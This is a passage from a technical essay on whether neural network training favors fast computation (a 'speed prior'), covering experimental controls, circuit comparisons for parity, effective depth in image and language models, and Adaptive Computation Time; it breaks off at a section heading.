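When gradient descent and random sampling produce the same functions equally often, training probably favors some functions mainly because they take up much more volume in parameter space than others, not because of the path it takes. Peleg and Hein's results and sparse parity show that this explanation doesn't always hold.

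Agreement between SGD and random sampling doesn't show why a function has a large volume. The function may have a short description, as in the work on P(f). A network with modest weights may also be able to compute it with a large margin, so that many small changes to those weights leave its answers the same. In that case the two methods could favor the function for different reasons, SGD because SGD increases the margin and random sampling because the function has more volume.

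A fast solution could also have a large volume. In the 70-layer network described earlier, the tree for 64-bit parity leaves 64 layers that only have to pass the result along, compared with seven for the chain. If those layers can do this with many different weights, random sampling will find the tree more often than the chain, even if nothing selects for speed. Mingard and colleagues' comparison could not detect this because, like P(f), it counts the chain and the tree as the same function.

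## What an experiment must hold fixed to tell the explanations apart

A test for a speed prior needs two solutions that have the same loss but take different amounts of computation to run. The solutions must also match in description length, parameter norm and ease of discovery, or the researchers must vary each of these separately. Otherwise a network might learn the faster solution because it is shorter, has smaller weights or is easier to find.

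In an untied residual network, the chain and the tree for 64-bit parity come close to this standard, because they differ mainly in serial depth (63 versus 6). Ease of discovery is harder to match, because gradient descent might reach one much sooner than the other.

Researchers could also change the description length without changing the speed. A tree that pairs the bits at random still needs 63 XORs and six rounds, but specifying the pairs in the first round alone takes about 146 bits. If training preferred this scrambled tree to an orderly chain, a preference for short programs couldn't be the reason. Even for a single weight, a smaller norm can mean a longer description. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) writes each weight as a fraction, so 0.02234 (1117/50,000) has a longer description than the larger weight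 0.1 (1/10).

### Four controls

Tying weights across steps makes a network looped, so repeating a step no longer adds to the parameter norm. If training still favors fast solutions with tied weights, a bias toward small weights is unlikely to be the cause.

Tying also changes the number of weights and how the network trains. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) compares looped networks that have 4.89 million weights with untied networks of the same total depth. At equal width, the untied networks have 19.6 or 39.1 million weights, and roughly matching the looped networks' count meant cutting their width from 192 to 96 or 66. *DeepLoop* (2026) points out that a change to a shared weight acts at every repetition and its effects accumulate. According to *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022), pathways that share more structure learn faster, so tying could make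 a slow, repetitive solution easier to find. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), looped networks learned a task at learning rates where untied networks of equal depth failed, so a comparison at a single learning rate can mislead.

Another control is to vary or remove weight decay, the penalty on the parameter norm. If small weights explain the preference, the preference should strengthen as weight decay increases. But gradient descent can keep weights small without a penalty, so removing weight decay doesn't remove all the pressure toward small weights. A better test also reverses which solution has the smaller norm. Changing the scale of the starting weights, as Mingard and colleagues did, can't replace this test because it also changes the preference for simple functions.

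Researchers can also replace gradient search with random sampling, which removes the effect of ease of discovery but still favors solutions that take up more volume in parameter space. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, show that two programs for the same function can differ in volume, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one of them. They run every program for the same fixed number of steps, so the preference doesn't come from a penalty on running time.

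Instead of sampling, an experiment can start the network at each solution in turn and continue training, so that neither solution has to be discovered. If networks move from the slow solution to the fast one but never back, something besides the initial search must favor the fast one.

The last control is an explicit penalty on steps. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* suggests adding a penalty to the loss for the average number of computations, or for the total size of a network that grows during training. Such a penalty shows whether the experiment can detect a preference for speed at all. Suppose a penalty of 0.001 per step makes networks switch from the chain to the tree, which saves 57 steps and so 0.057 in loss, but a penalty of 0.0001 does not. If networks still learn the chain with no penalty, any built-in preference for speed is probably weaker than a penalty of 0.001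 per step.

The table shows what should happen to a preference for the fast solution if only one of the explanations is correct.

| Control | Speed | Description length | Parameter norm | Ease of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie weights across steps | Remains | Weakens if each repeated step had needed its own description | Weakens or reverses | Could change either way, because the gradients change |
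| Remove the norm penalty | Remains | Remains | Weakens | Remains if training steps stay equally effective |
| Sample weights at random | Remains only if fast solutions have more volume | Remains | Remains if the sampling favors small weights | Disappears |
| Start at each solution in turn | Networks move to the faster one | Networks move to the shorter one | Networks move to the one with the smaller norm | Networks stay where they start |
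| Put a price on steps | The fast solution wins even at a price of zero | With lengths matched, it wins only above zero | With norms matched, it wins only above zero | The price matters only if a downhill path leads to the fast solution |

If the fast solution also has the longer description and the larger norm, the most informative control is to start training at each solution. Speed predicts that the network will move toward the fast solution, description length and norm predict that it will move away, and ease of discovery predicts that it will stay where it started. But a network may also stay because no downhill path leads out, even if training is biased toward the other solution.

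### A network that starts with both circuits

A more direct test puts a fast and a slow circuit for the same function into one network, then checks which one the network uses after training. The idea of building circuits by hand comes from a reader's comment on Hubinger's post *Musings on the Speed Prior*. The reader suggested programming some circuits into a network, setting the other weights at random, and seeing whether the network learns to use the programmed circuits. The comment doesn't mention weight decay or comparing two circuits for the same function.

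Building such circuits is practical. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes a method for writing exact circuits into the weights of a pretrained language model without gradient training. Older tools can turn a short program into the weights of a small Transformer. These weights don't look like those of trained networks, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an extra training stage that makes them look more typical while preserving the circuit.

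The closest precedent is a simulation in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023). It combines two fixed circuits, a general one that is right on all inputs and one that has memorized the training data. Training adjusts only how strongly each circuit contributes to the output. The researchers set how much parameter norm each circuit needs and how quickly training can strengthen it. In one version, the general circuit needed half as much norm as the memorizing one but received a gradient 200 times weaker at the start. The memorizing circuit dominated early in training, and the general one later replaced it.

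To test speed, the two circuits should be the tree and the chain for 64-bit parity. An untied residual network with 70 blocks has room for both side by side, along with some spare units that start with small random weights. The output is a score, and a positive score means that the parity is 1:

score = w_fast × F(x) + w_slow × S(x)

F(x) and S(x) are the answers of the tree and the chain, written as +1 or −1. They always agree, so the loss depends only on the sum of w_fast and w_slow. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give a logistic loss of 0.127. If training can change only these two output weights, both receive the same gradient, and the difference between them never changes. A preference for speed therefore couldn't appear here, however long training ran. To test for one, researchers must also let training change the weights inside the circuits.

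Weight decay makes the outcome harder to interpret. Varma and colleagues assume that the norm of a circuit with output weight w is P × w^(1/κ). P is its norm when w is 1, and κ is roughly the number of layers that training can scale up or down. They prove that when two circuits give identical outputs on the training data, the lowest total loss depends on κ:

- If κ is below 2, both circuits keep some weight. With κ = 1.2 and norms of 1 and 2, the cheaper circuit gets eight times as much weight as the other.
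- If κ is 2 or more, the cheaper circuit gets all the weight.

When κ is above 2 and the norms are equal, the penalty is lowest when either circuit has all the weight. Weight decay can then let a circuit with a small early lead take over completely, so a single run in which the tree takes over would be weak evidence.

Half the runs should start with a larger output weight on the tree, and half with a larger one on the chain. The researchers would repeat both kinds with and without weight decay. They could also set the strength of weight decay separately for each circuit, so that the penalties are equal in some runs and lower for the chain in others. The loss should never reach exactly zero, or the networks without weight decay would stop changing.

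If ease of discovery explains the choice, the network should learn the circuit with the head start or the stronger gradient. If parameter norm explains it, the network should learn the circuit with the lower penalty under weight decay, even if that circuit is the chain. Without weight decay, that preference should be much weaker. Replacing the tree with its scrambled version tests description length, because a preference for shorter descriptions would then favor the orderly chain.

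The results would favor speed alone if the tree replaced the chain without weight decay, even when the chain started ahead. The tree would also have to win when weight decay favored the chain and when the scrambled version made the tree's description longer. Researchers would then have to look for the mechanism, since the loss has no term for the number of steps. For example, if small random changes to the weights do more damage in a longer computation, the tree might win because it fits the data better during noisy training, rather than because it is fast.

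If neither circuit grows relative to the other, the researchers can penalize each step a circuit takes, weighting the penalty by that circuit's share of the output. This would show how strong a preference for speed has to be before the experiment can detect it.

### Other reasons the fast solution might win

Extra steps often lower the loss as well, which may not show up in the accuracy. A solution that gives every correct answer a score of 2 and one that gives every correct answer a score of 3 are both 100% accurate, but their losses are 0.127 and 0.049. Researchers therefore need to compare losses and check that the spare layers can't lower them further.

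The same problem affects experiments that start from a perfect solution. Abudy and colleagues built networks that predict strings from simple artificial languages as well as possible, then continued training under different penalties. On matched parentheses, an evolutionary search with a penalty on squared weights lowered the total training loss from 1,544.5 to 1,537.3 but slightly raised the test loss. The search left the perfect solution because overfitting a finite set of examples lowered the loss. This result therefore can't show which of two equally good solutions training is more likely to reach.

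Shallow paths can also receive stronger gradients. Suppose one path has two layers, another has six, and every weight starts at 0.1. The gradient for each weight includes the product of the other weights in its path, which is 0.1 in the short path and 0.00001 in the long one. The short path can therefore learn much faster, even if both would eventually work equally well. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies networks without ReLUs that add up the outputs of several paths, and finds that the shallower path takes over when training steps are small.

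A large learning rate can change which solution training reaches, because gradient descent can't settle where the loss curves too sharply. In Kim and Lee's analysis, the curvature has to be below 2 divided by the learning rate. If the target has size 1, the curvature is 2 when the two-layer path produces the whole output and 6 when the six-layer path does. At a learning rate of 0.5 the limit is 4, so training would leave the deep solution but could stay at the shallow one. At a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, and both are stable. A move from a slow solution to a fast one could therefore come entirely from the learning rate. Even in the flattest solution, the six-layer path produces about 9% of the output. Experiments should use several learning rates and match the gradients that reach the two circuits.

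The parameter norm can change without changing what the network computes. Many networks contain normalization layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights just before such a layer by 10 changes the norm but not the output. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) calls this property scale invariance. When the norm of these weights is smaller, each training step has a larger effect. A common measure of this effect, given in *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), is the learning rate divided by the squared norm. By this measure, halving the weights makes a step four times as effective.

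Removing weight decay from a network with normalization layers changes the effective learning rate as well as the norm penalty. *Rotational Equilibrium* cites experiments in which the change in effective learning rate accounts for most of the benefit of weight decay. The effective rate may also fluctuate during a run. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) analyzes a simple model in which a constant learning rate with weight decay produces recurring swings instead of a stable balance. Researchers should therefore build the two-circuit network without normalization layers, or fix its norm and set the learning rate directly.

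Finally, a probe, which estimates what a network is computing from its internal activity or outputs, can miss a computation. Varma and colleagues used one to separate a general method for modular addition from memorization. They attributed the part of the output that matched a trigonometric formula to the general method, and the rest to memorization. On the training data, both favor the right answer, so the part that matches the formula can include some memorization. They warn that their measure probably overstates the general method and understates memorization.

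The tree and the chain agree on every input, which makes them even harder to separate. If a probe finds the correct parity after six blocks, the network has computed it early, but the output may still depend on the chain. Removing a circuit can also mislead: with output weights of 1 and 1, removing the tree cuts the score from 2 to 1 but leaves accuracy at 100%. A better test is to flip an intermediate result inside one circuit and measure how much the score changes.

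Training might also build a third parity circuit in the spare units. The researchers know exactly which circuits the network contains before training, but not after. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* notes that no established method yields provably correct circuits for real Transformers.

### Equal training loss and different answers elsewhere

Two solutions can have the same training loss and still compute different functions. The parity shortcut, for example, skips bits that are always zero in training. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* also mentions replacing a loop with a fixed number of steps, which fails on inputs that need more steps than any training example.

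If a network learned either shortcut, researchers couldn't attribute this to speed alone, because the shortcut and the full rule are different functions and random weights may produce one much more often than the other. Varma and colleagues' two circuits also compute different functions, since they agree only on the training data. The tree and the chain avoid this problem because they give the same output for every input. When two solutions disagree outside the training data, testing a network on inputs where they differ can show which one it learned, but finding out why still requires the other controls.

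## Findings that have been read as a bias toward shallow computation

In a reply to *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, the reader who asked about a bias toward minimal depth cited three papers. They measure how early a network separates the classes, how many independent directions its features use, and how much of the gradient passes through short paths, but none compares solutions matched in the ways a test for a speed prior requires. More recent papers address similar questions about language models.

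### Layers that separate the classes early

*On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) defines a network's effective depth using a simple classifier. At each layer, the classifier averages the features (the layer's output numbers) of the training images in each class, then assigns every image to the class with the nearest average. The effective depth is the first layer at which the classifier mislabels no more than a chosen share of the training images, such as 1%.

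In one experiment, Galanti and colleagues trained networks of various depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks were plain stacks of layers, without residual connections. In every network with at least eight hidden layers, the eighth layer and all later ones sorted nearly 100% of the training images correctly. They put the effective depth of these networks at 7, however many layers the networks had. Adding layers also hardly changed the effective depth of networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

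Randomizing 2% of the labels raised the effective depth of a ten-layer network trained on digits from 5 to 10, the maximum. Part of this jump follows from the definition of effective depth. The error threshold was 1%, but a layer that separated the real digits perfectly would disagree with about 1.8% of the labels, since one random label in ten is right by chance. No layer could meet the threshold until the network had memorized some of the wrong labels. On the photographs, with a threshold of 2%, randomizing 10% or 25% of the labels raised the effective depth only from 5 to 6.

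This measure identifies the first layer from which one could read off the class. Later layers can still do useful work by pulling images of the same class closer together, which makes the network more confident and lowers the loss after accuracy has reached 100%. Galanti and colleagues also note that SGD finds networks with low effective depth, but not necessarily the lowest depth that would separate the classes.

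### Low rank in deeper networks

Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, measured how many independent directions a network's features use. Their measure starts from the singular values of a matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs in each direction. Dividing these values by their total gives shares σ̄ᵢ, and the effective rank is the entropy of the shares:

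effective rank = −Σ σ̄ᵢ log σ̄ᵢ

It is about 3.5 for 32 equal singular values and close to 0 if one value dominates.

The researchers drew thousands of random networks with 1 to 16 layers and compared the last-layer features that each produced for 256 inputs. Deeper networks had lower effective rank before training. The same was true after training, even among networks that all fitted their data perfectly. Shallow linear networks that started at the low rank typical of a 32-layer one still ended with a higher rank than deep ones.

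The reader's comment pointed out that the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has the highest possible complexity by this measure because all its singular values are equal. Yet it takes no computation and has a very short description, so a preference for low rank is not the same as a preference for speed or short programs. Huh and colleagues claim only that the features become simpler, not that the function does.

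The comment linked rank to depth in another way. Multiplying many matrices in sequence makes the weaker directions fade, so a circuit with many such steps eventually can't carry out a high-rank function. Suppose each layer preserves one direction and halves another. After ten layers, the second direction is about a thousandth as strong as the first. When Huh and colleagues trained ReLU networks to copy linear functions, shallow networks fitted the data exactly, but very deep ones failed on functions of high rank. Those deep networks had a higher training loss, so the experiment shows a limit on what training reached rather than a bias among solutions that fit equally well.

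In a plain network, every solution passes through every layer, so this fading can't make training favor a circuit with fewer layers. In a residual network, a solution can use fewer layers, but the running total prevents most of the fading. If each of the ten layers adds a tenth of its output to the total, the two directions grow by factors of 1.1 and 1.05 per layer, and the second is still 63% as strong as the first after ten layers. In a small experiment on linear residual networks, Huh and colleagues found that effective rank stopped falling after about eight layers. The proposed mechanism is therefore weakest in the networks where it could favor shallow circuits.

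### Short paths in residual networks

Residual image networks are built from modules of a few layers each. A signal can go through or skip each module, so a network with 54 modules contains 2⁵⁴ paths. More than 95% of these paths go through 19 to 35 modules.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured how much paths of each length contribute to training. They sent the gradient back along random paths of each length in a trained 54-module image classifier, then multiplied the average gradient for each length by the number of paths of that length. Nearly all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

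A simple calculation reproduces this range. Suppose the gradient shrinks to a quarter of its size whenever it goes through a module and stays the same when it skips one. The contribution of all paths with k modules is then:

(number of ways to choose k modules out of 54) × (1/4)^k

Paths of about 11 modules contribute the most gradient, and paths of 5 to 17 modules contribute roughly 97% of the total. Short paths can therefore supply most of the gradient simply because each module passes on less of it than the skip connection does.

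Veit and colleagues also trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen modules for each batch, which kept most paths short. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant. Long paths were evidently unnecessary for training on this task. The experiment doesn't show whether training would produce a deep or a shallow solution if both fitted equally well.

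In another test, the researchers deleted single modules after training. Most deletions barely affected the residual network, whereas deleting any layer of a plain 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing a layer that only rearranges its inputs would also scramble what the next layer receives, so this result doesn't show that every layer of the plain network was computing something useful.

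### The image results under the four explanations

Nearly all of these results fit several explanations:

| | Classes separate by about the same layer | Deeper networks have lower rank | Gradient comes from short paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fits | No clear prediction, because every solution runs through all the layers | Fits, if the answers also depend mainly on short paths |
| Description length | Fits, if the later layers repeat a simple step | Fits, because a low-rank matrix takes fewer numbers to write down | No clear prediction |
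| Parameter norm | Fits, because the later layers have less to carry | Fits for trained networks | Fits, because smaller weights pass on less gradient |
| Ease of discovery | Fits, because training improves all the layers at once | Can't be the only cause | Fits, because larger gradients produce faster learning |

Galanti and colleagues trained all their networks with weight decay, which could favor early separation. A linear layer that copies 400 channels unchanged needs squared weights that add up to 400. If earlier layers have already separated ten classes, a later layer may need to carry only about ten directions, which takes squared weights that add up to about 10. The networks also had normalization layers, so their weights could shrink without changing the output, which weakens this argument but doesn't rule out weight decay as a possible cause.

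Preferring small weights can also favor low-rank maps, and more strongly in deeper networks. For example, one linear map might stretch one direction by a factor of 2 and remove the rest, while another leaves two directions unchanged and removes the rest. In a single layer, their squared weights add up to 4 and 2. If each map is split equally across ten layers, the totals are about 11.5 and 20, so the map that keeps only one direction now has the smaller total.

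In *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, Wang and Jacot (2024) show that SGD with weight decay can jump from high-rank solutions to low-rank ones in deep linear networks, but not back. In *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025) find that the low-rank bias in weight matrices grows with stronger weight decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches, and they conclude that weight decay is essential for this bias. Weight decay can't explain everything Huh and colleagues saw, since they found low-rank features in random networks before any training.

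With small starting weights, ease of discovery could explain why networks learn low-rank solutions. The literature review in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports that linear networks with small enough starting weights learn greedily, finding low-rank solutions first and raising the rank only as training continues. If training stops once the loss is low, the network will then have low rank, even if no property of the finished network influences training. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Daniely, Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz) shows that shallow linear models need exponentially small starting weights to learn in this gradual way.

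Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that when two-layer networks start with small weights, their features cluster around a few directions early in training. The number of directions doesn't depend on the layer's width. But results for linear networks don't always carry over to ReLU networks. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps may not minimize rank in ReLU networks.

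Only the work of Huh and colleagues comes close to excluding one of the four explanations. Besides studying the random networks, they trained linear networks with an evolutionary method and with random search, which kept the best of 100,000 random draws. Deeper networks had lower rank under both methods. The comparison is imperfect because random search was the only method that didn't reach zero training error, but the path gradient descent takes can't be the only reason for the low rank. They conjecture that low-rank solutions take up more of the parameter space in deeper networks.

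Shortcut learning in image classifiers is similarly ambiguous. The networks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) relied only on the simplest predictive feature, while *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) found that networks choose features much as an optimal compressor would.

### How language models use their layers

Language models are residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, so they could leave many of their dozens of layers unused. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) looked for unused layers, mainly in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school math problems. Around the middle of the network, the layers' contributions became much smaller relative to the running total.

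Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on the model's computation for later tokens, but it affected the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see what it would predict. These predictions moved toward the final one from about the middle of the network onward. The second half therefore seems to refine the current prediction more than it computes intermediate results for later use.

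To find out what extra layers do, the researchers compared two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion weights and a deeper one with 14 billion. They trained linear maps to predict the activity of each layer in the larger model from each layer in the smaller one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative position, such as halfway through both networks. The deeper model appears to spread a similar computation over more layers.

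Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured effective depth in the same family. One of their measures finds the layer where the average contribution changes from erasing features in the running total to strengthening them. Another finds the first layer whose five most likely tokens overlap with the final five by more than 30%. For the versions trained to follow instructions, the results on school math problems were:

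| Size of model | Layers | Effective depth, by change from erasing to strengthening | Effective depth, by token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 28 | 20 | 23 |
| 7 billion weights | 28 | 20 | 26 |
| 14 billion weights | 48 | 32 | 45 |
| 32 billion weights | 64 | 46 | 60 |

Effective depth stayed at about 7 in the image classifiers as Galanti and colleagues added layers, but in the language models it grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The definitions of effective depth differ, and the results depend heavily on which measure is used. The largest model has 18 layers left over by one measure and only 4 by the other. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, a third measure gave an effective depth of 1 on school math, compared with 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

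Training models to write out long chains of reasoning didn't increase their effective depth. This suggests that those models reason better because they write more tokens, not because they compute more in each pass.

### Harder problems and removable layers

A model might use all its layers even when it could compute a simple answer in a few. Csordás and colleagues tested this with math problems of different difficulty and with questions that require different numbers of reasoning steps, and found no sign that later layers mattered more for harder problems. Hu and colleagues also found little change in layer use between everyday language tasks and high school math contests.

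*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled task, in which models read short stories about family relationships and had to say how two people were related. Finding the answer required combining 2 to 10 relationships, but the answer was always a single token, so the model did all the computation in one forward pass.

Some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, reached plausible answers several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones, but most smaller models didn't. The researchers also replaced a model's internal activity at selected points with its activity on a slightly different story, to find where information about a relationship moved between tokens. Models generally used more layers to move this information when the chains were longer. The pattern became clearer after further training on the task, especially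 when the training wasn't designed to preserve the model's general language ability.

These results weaken the claim that language models always use the same depth. But they don't show a preference for speed, because combining ten relationships may require more layers than combining two.

The effect of removing a layer also depends on the test, so a layer can look nearly useless on one and necessary on another. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that the early layers matter most for retrieving information and for the probability a model gives to a text, while the middle and late layers are essential for reasoning and for generating text.

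Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluated about 53,000 versions of language models from four families, each with different layers removed. In some versions, they replaced the missing layers with a linear map. Removing layers from separate parts of the network worked best without this repair, while removing a single continuous block worked best with it. Whether a model can do without a layer thus depends partly on what replaces it. A linear map also seems able to stand in for much of what several neighboring layers do together, although each may be hard to remove alone.

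### Whether repeated refinement is a preference for speed

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) suggests why language models use their extra layers. In one Pythia model, 99.6% of tokens received similar small updates across the middle layers. Most of the tokens that stopped changing early were the first tokens of documents. The average update was also smaller in deeper models, shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/depth.

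Liu and colleagues propose that most layers make similar estimates with partly independent errors, and that adding the estimates together averages out the errors. The typical error then falls as 1/√L with L layers. Because the loss near its minimum grows with the square of the error, the part of the loss due to limited depth falls as 1/L. Fitting about 200 data points from earlier language models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with the predicted exponent of 1.

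Liu and colleagues also trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer one. The exponent was close to 1 when the 128 layers had independent random weights. When the layers all had the same weights, it rose to about 3 with enough training, because the smaller networks could then approximate one smooth process in larger steps. The language models look more like the first case, but the researchers can't rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same pattern.

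If training strongly preferred to use few layers, two models that differed only in depth would finish their computation at about the same layer, and the deeper one would leave its remaining layers unused. The language model results count against a strong preference, but they can't exclude a weak one, because a language model's loss never reaches zero and extra layers keep lowering it. Suppose limited depth adds 0.1 to the loss of a 50-layer model. By the 1/L rule, adding another layer would reduce the loss by about 0.002. Training would still use that layer unless the preference for few layers outweighed this gain.

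The results look more favorable to speed if speed means low serial depth, that is, few steps that must happen in sequence. Layers that make separate estimates don't depend on each other's outputs, so a model with many such layers could in principle run them in parallel.

Even so, low serial depth has other possible causes. Liu and colleagues suspect that residual connections encourage averaging, and Veit and colleagues' gradient measurements also suggest this. Csordás and colleagues note that the running total grows from layer to layer. If each layer adds an independent update of length 1, the total has a length of about 5 after 25 layers and 8 after 64, so an update of the same length has less and less effect. Larger weights in the later layers could offset this, but weight decay discourages them.

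Language models can also learn computations that need several layers in sequence, such as the induction heads that Csordás and colleagues mention, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The researchers trained standard Transformers and MoEUT, which shares weights across layers, from scratch on math problems. All the models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, and the effect was stronger in MoEUT. If a general preference for speed kept computation shallow, one would expect the opposite. The result fits better with the idea that long computations are harder to learn, or require a larger parameter norm, when layers have separate weights. However, the depth comparison covers only four example problems, and MoEUT differs from a standard Transformer in more than its shared weights.

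## Whether networks that can stop early learn to do so

Unlike the language models in the previous section, a looped network with a halting unit can learn to run for a shorter or longer time, so a preference for speed should be easiest to see in such a network. But designers usually train these networks with a ponder cost, a penalty for running longer, which can itself make them stop early.

### How Adaptive Computation Time works

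Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a halting unit to a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step and carries a state (a list of numbers) from one step to the next. For each input, the network does the following:

1. It updates its state and calculates a candidate output from it.
2. The halting unit multiplies the state by its own weights, adds a bias, and converts the sum into a halting value between 0 and 1.
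3. If the halting values so far add up to less than 0.99, the network goes back to the first item. Otherwise it stops.
4. The network averages its candidate outputs. Each one's share in the average is its halting value, except that the last one gets the remainder, which brings the total to exactly 1.

The network averages its states in the same way and carries the result over to the next input.

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so the network stops after the third step. The three candidate outputs get shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

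The ponder cost adds τ × (number of steps + remainder) to the training loss, where τ is a constant the designer chooses. In the example, it adds 3.2τ. The number of steps changes only in jumps, so Graves treats it as fixed when calculating gradients, and only the remainder contributes to the penalty's gradient. This pushes up the earlier halting values until their total reaches 0.99 one step sooner.

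### The gradient for an unnecessary step

For a network that stops at step N, Graves derives the gradient for the halting value hₙ of any earlier step n:

gradient for hₙ = (∂L/∂y) · (yₙ − y_N) + (∂L/∂s) · (sₙ − s_N) − τ

Here L is the loss without the ponder cost, y and s are the averaged output and state, and yₙ and sₙ are the output and state at step n. Raising hₙ moves some of the weight in the average from the last step to step n, so the formula compares those two steps.

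Suppose the network already has its answer at step n, so the later steps change neither the output nor the state. Both differences are then zero, and only −τ remains. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the ponder cost raises hₙ and brings the network closer to stopping there. If τ is zero, the whole gradient is zero, and the network isn't pushed either to stop at step n or to continue.

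This indifference applies only after the answer is ready. If the three steps in the example give scores of 0, 2 and 2 on a yes-or-no task where a positive score is correct, the average score is 1.4. Under the usual logistic loss, the gradient for the first halting value is then about 0.40, so training lowers that value and reduces the unfinished output's weight in the average. Without a ponder cost, the gradient for the second halting value is zero.

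Training can lengthen the run in this way even though the extra steps don't change the output. If the first halting value falls from 0.3 to 0.05 and the others stay the same, the total after three steps is only 0.95, so the network runs a fourth step although its output has not changed since the second. In a real network, the same weights produce every halting value, so lowering the early ones can also raise or lower the later ones.

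### Small halting weights can look like a preference for speed

Extra iterations don't add to a looped network's parameter norm, as an earlier section showed, but the halting unit must have large weights to produce some running times.

If the halting unit's weights and bias shrink to zero, every halting value is 0.5, so the total reaches 1 at the second step and the network stops there. Running for ten steps requires halting values of about 0.1, which means the unit's weighted inputs and bias must sum to about −2.2. Running for 100 steps requires a sum of about −4.6. Weight decay on the halting unit therefore shortens long runs even if the ponder cost is zero, and an observer could mistake this for a preference for speed.

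If one step is enough to solve the task, a preference for speed favors stopping after one step, while weight decay on the halting unit favors two. Stopping after one step requires a halting value of at least 0.99, which takes a sum of about 4.6, as far from zero as the sum for 100 steps.

The number of steps a network takes at the start of training can also affect how many it takes at the end. Graves sets the initial halting bias to 1 to prevent very long runs early in training. If the other halting weights start small, the first halting values are about 0.73 and the network begins with two steps per input. A short running time at the end may therefore be left over from the start, in which case it reflects ease of discovery.

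### Running times on parity and other tasks

Graves tested the method on parity. Each input had 64 positions, a random number of which held 1 or −1 while the rest held 0, and the network had to determine whether the number of 1s was odd or even. Without the halting unit, the network ran only one step per input and got almost 40% wrong on average. With the halting unit and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%.

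For each value of the penalty τ, Graves trained 20 networks from different random starting weights. At low penalties, their running times varied widely, and Graves concluded that training can find many correct solutions that differ in speed. At intermediate penalties, the running time of the more successful networks grew roughly in line with the number of bits. Some networks with the lowest penalties slowed down sharply beyond about 32 bits, which suggests an inefficient algorithm. Graves speculated that higher penalties make networks process larger chunks of the input at each step.

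A strong built-in preference for speed should have given the low-penalty networks similar, short running times. Their running times varied widely, which is evidence against a strong preference but doesn't rule out a weak one. Some networks may also have stayed at the first solution they reached because no downhill path led to a faster one.

In another experiment, networks applied up to ten logic operations in a row to pairs of bits. Some took more than ten steps for a single operation, even though a ponder cost penalized extra steps.

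Graves states that a network without a limit will tend to ponder each input for as long as possible, because this lets it avoid making predictions and errors. He adds the ponder cost for this reason, but the experiments don't test the claim. On the parity task, the weight on the ponder cost, τ, ranged from 0.0001 to 1 and was never zero.

The reason Graves gives is also doubtful, because the network makes one prediction per input however long it runs. Once there is a maximum number of steps, waiting doesn't avoid an error. The gradient formula implies that longer runs help only if they improve the output or state. The networks settled far below the usual limit of 100 steps in all the experiments, but they also had a ponder cost and a starting bias toward short runs.

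A variation on the ponder cost gives more direct evidence that networks use extra steps when these add little to the penalty. Graves tried penalizing networks for the expected number of steps instead of the total. The networks learned to set the first halting value just below the threshold and the next ones to zero, which kept the expected number small while they continued to run. The last step had only a tiny weight in the average, but its output and state contained such large numbers that they dominated it.

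Graves also trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. The networks took extra steps at spaces and punctuation, but not on unpredictable strings such as ID numbers. The ponder cost is enough to explain this, since more steps can't improve a guess about a random digit and would only add to the penalty.

### A prior over stopping times

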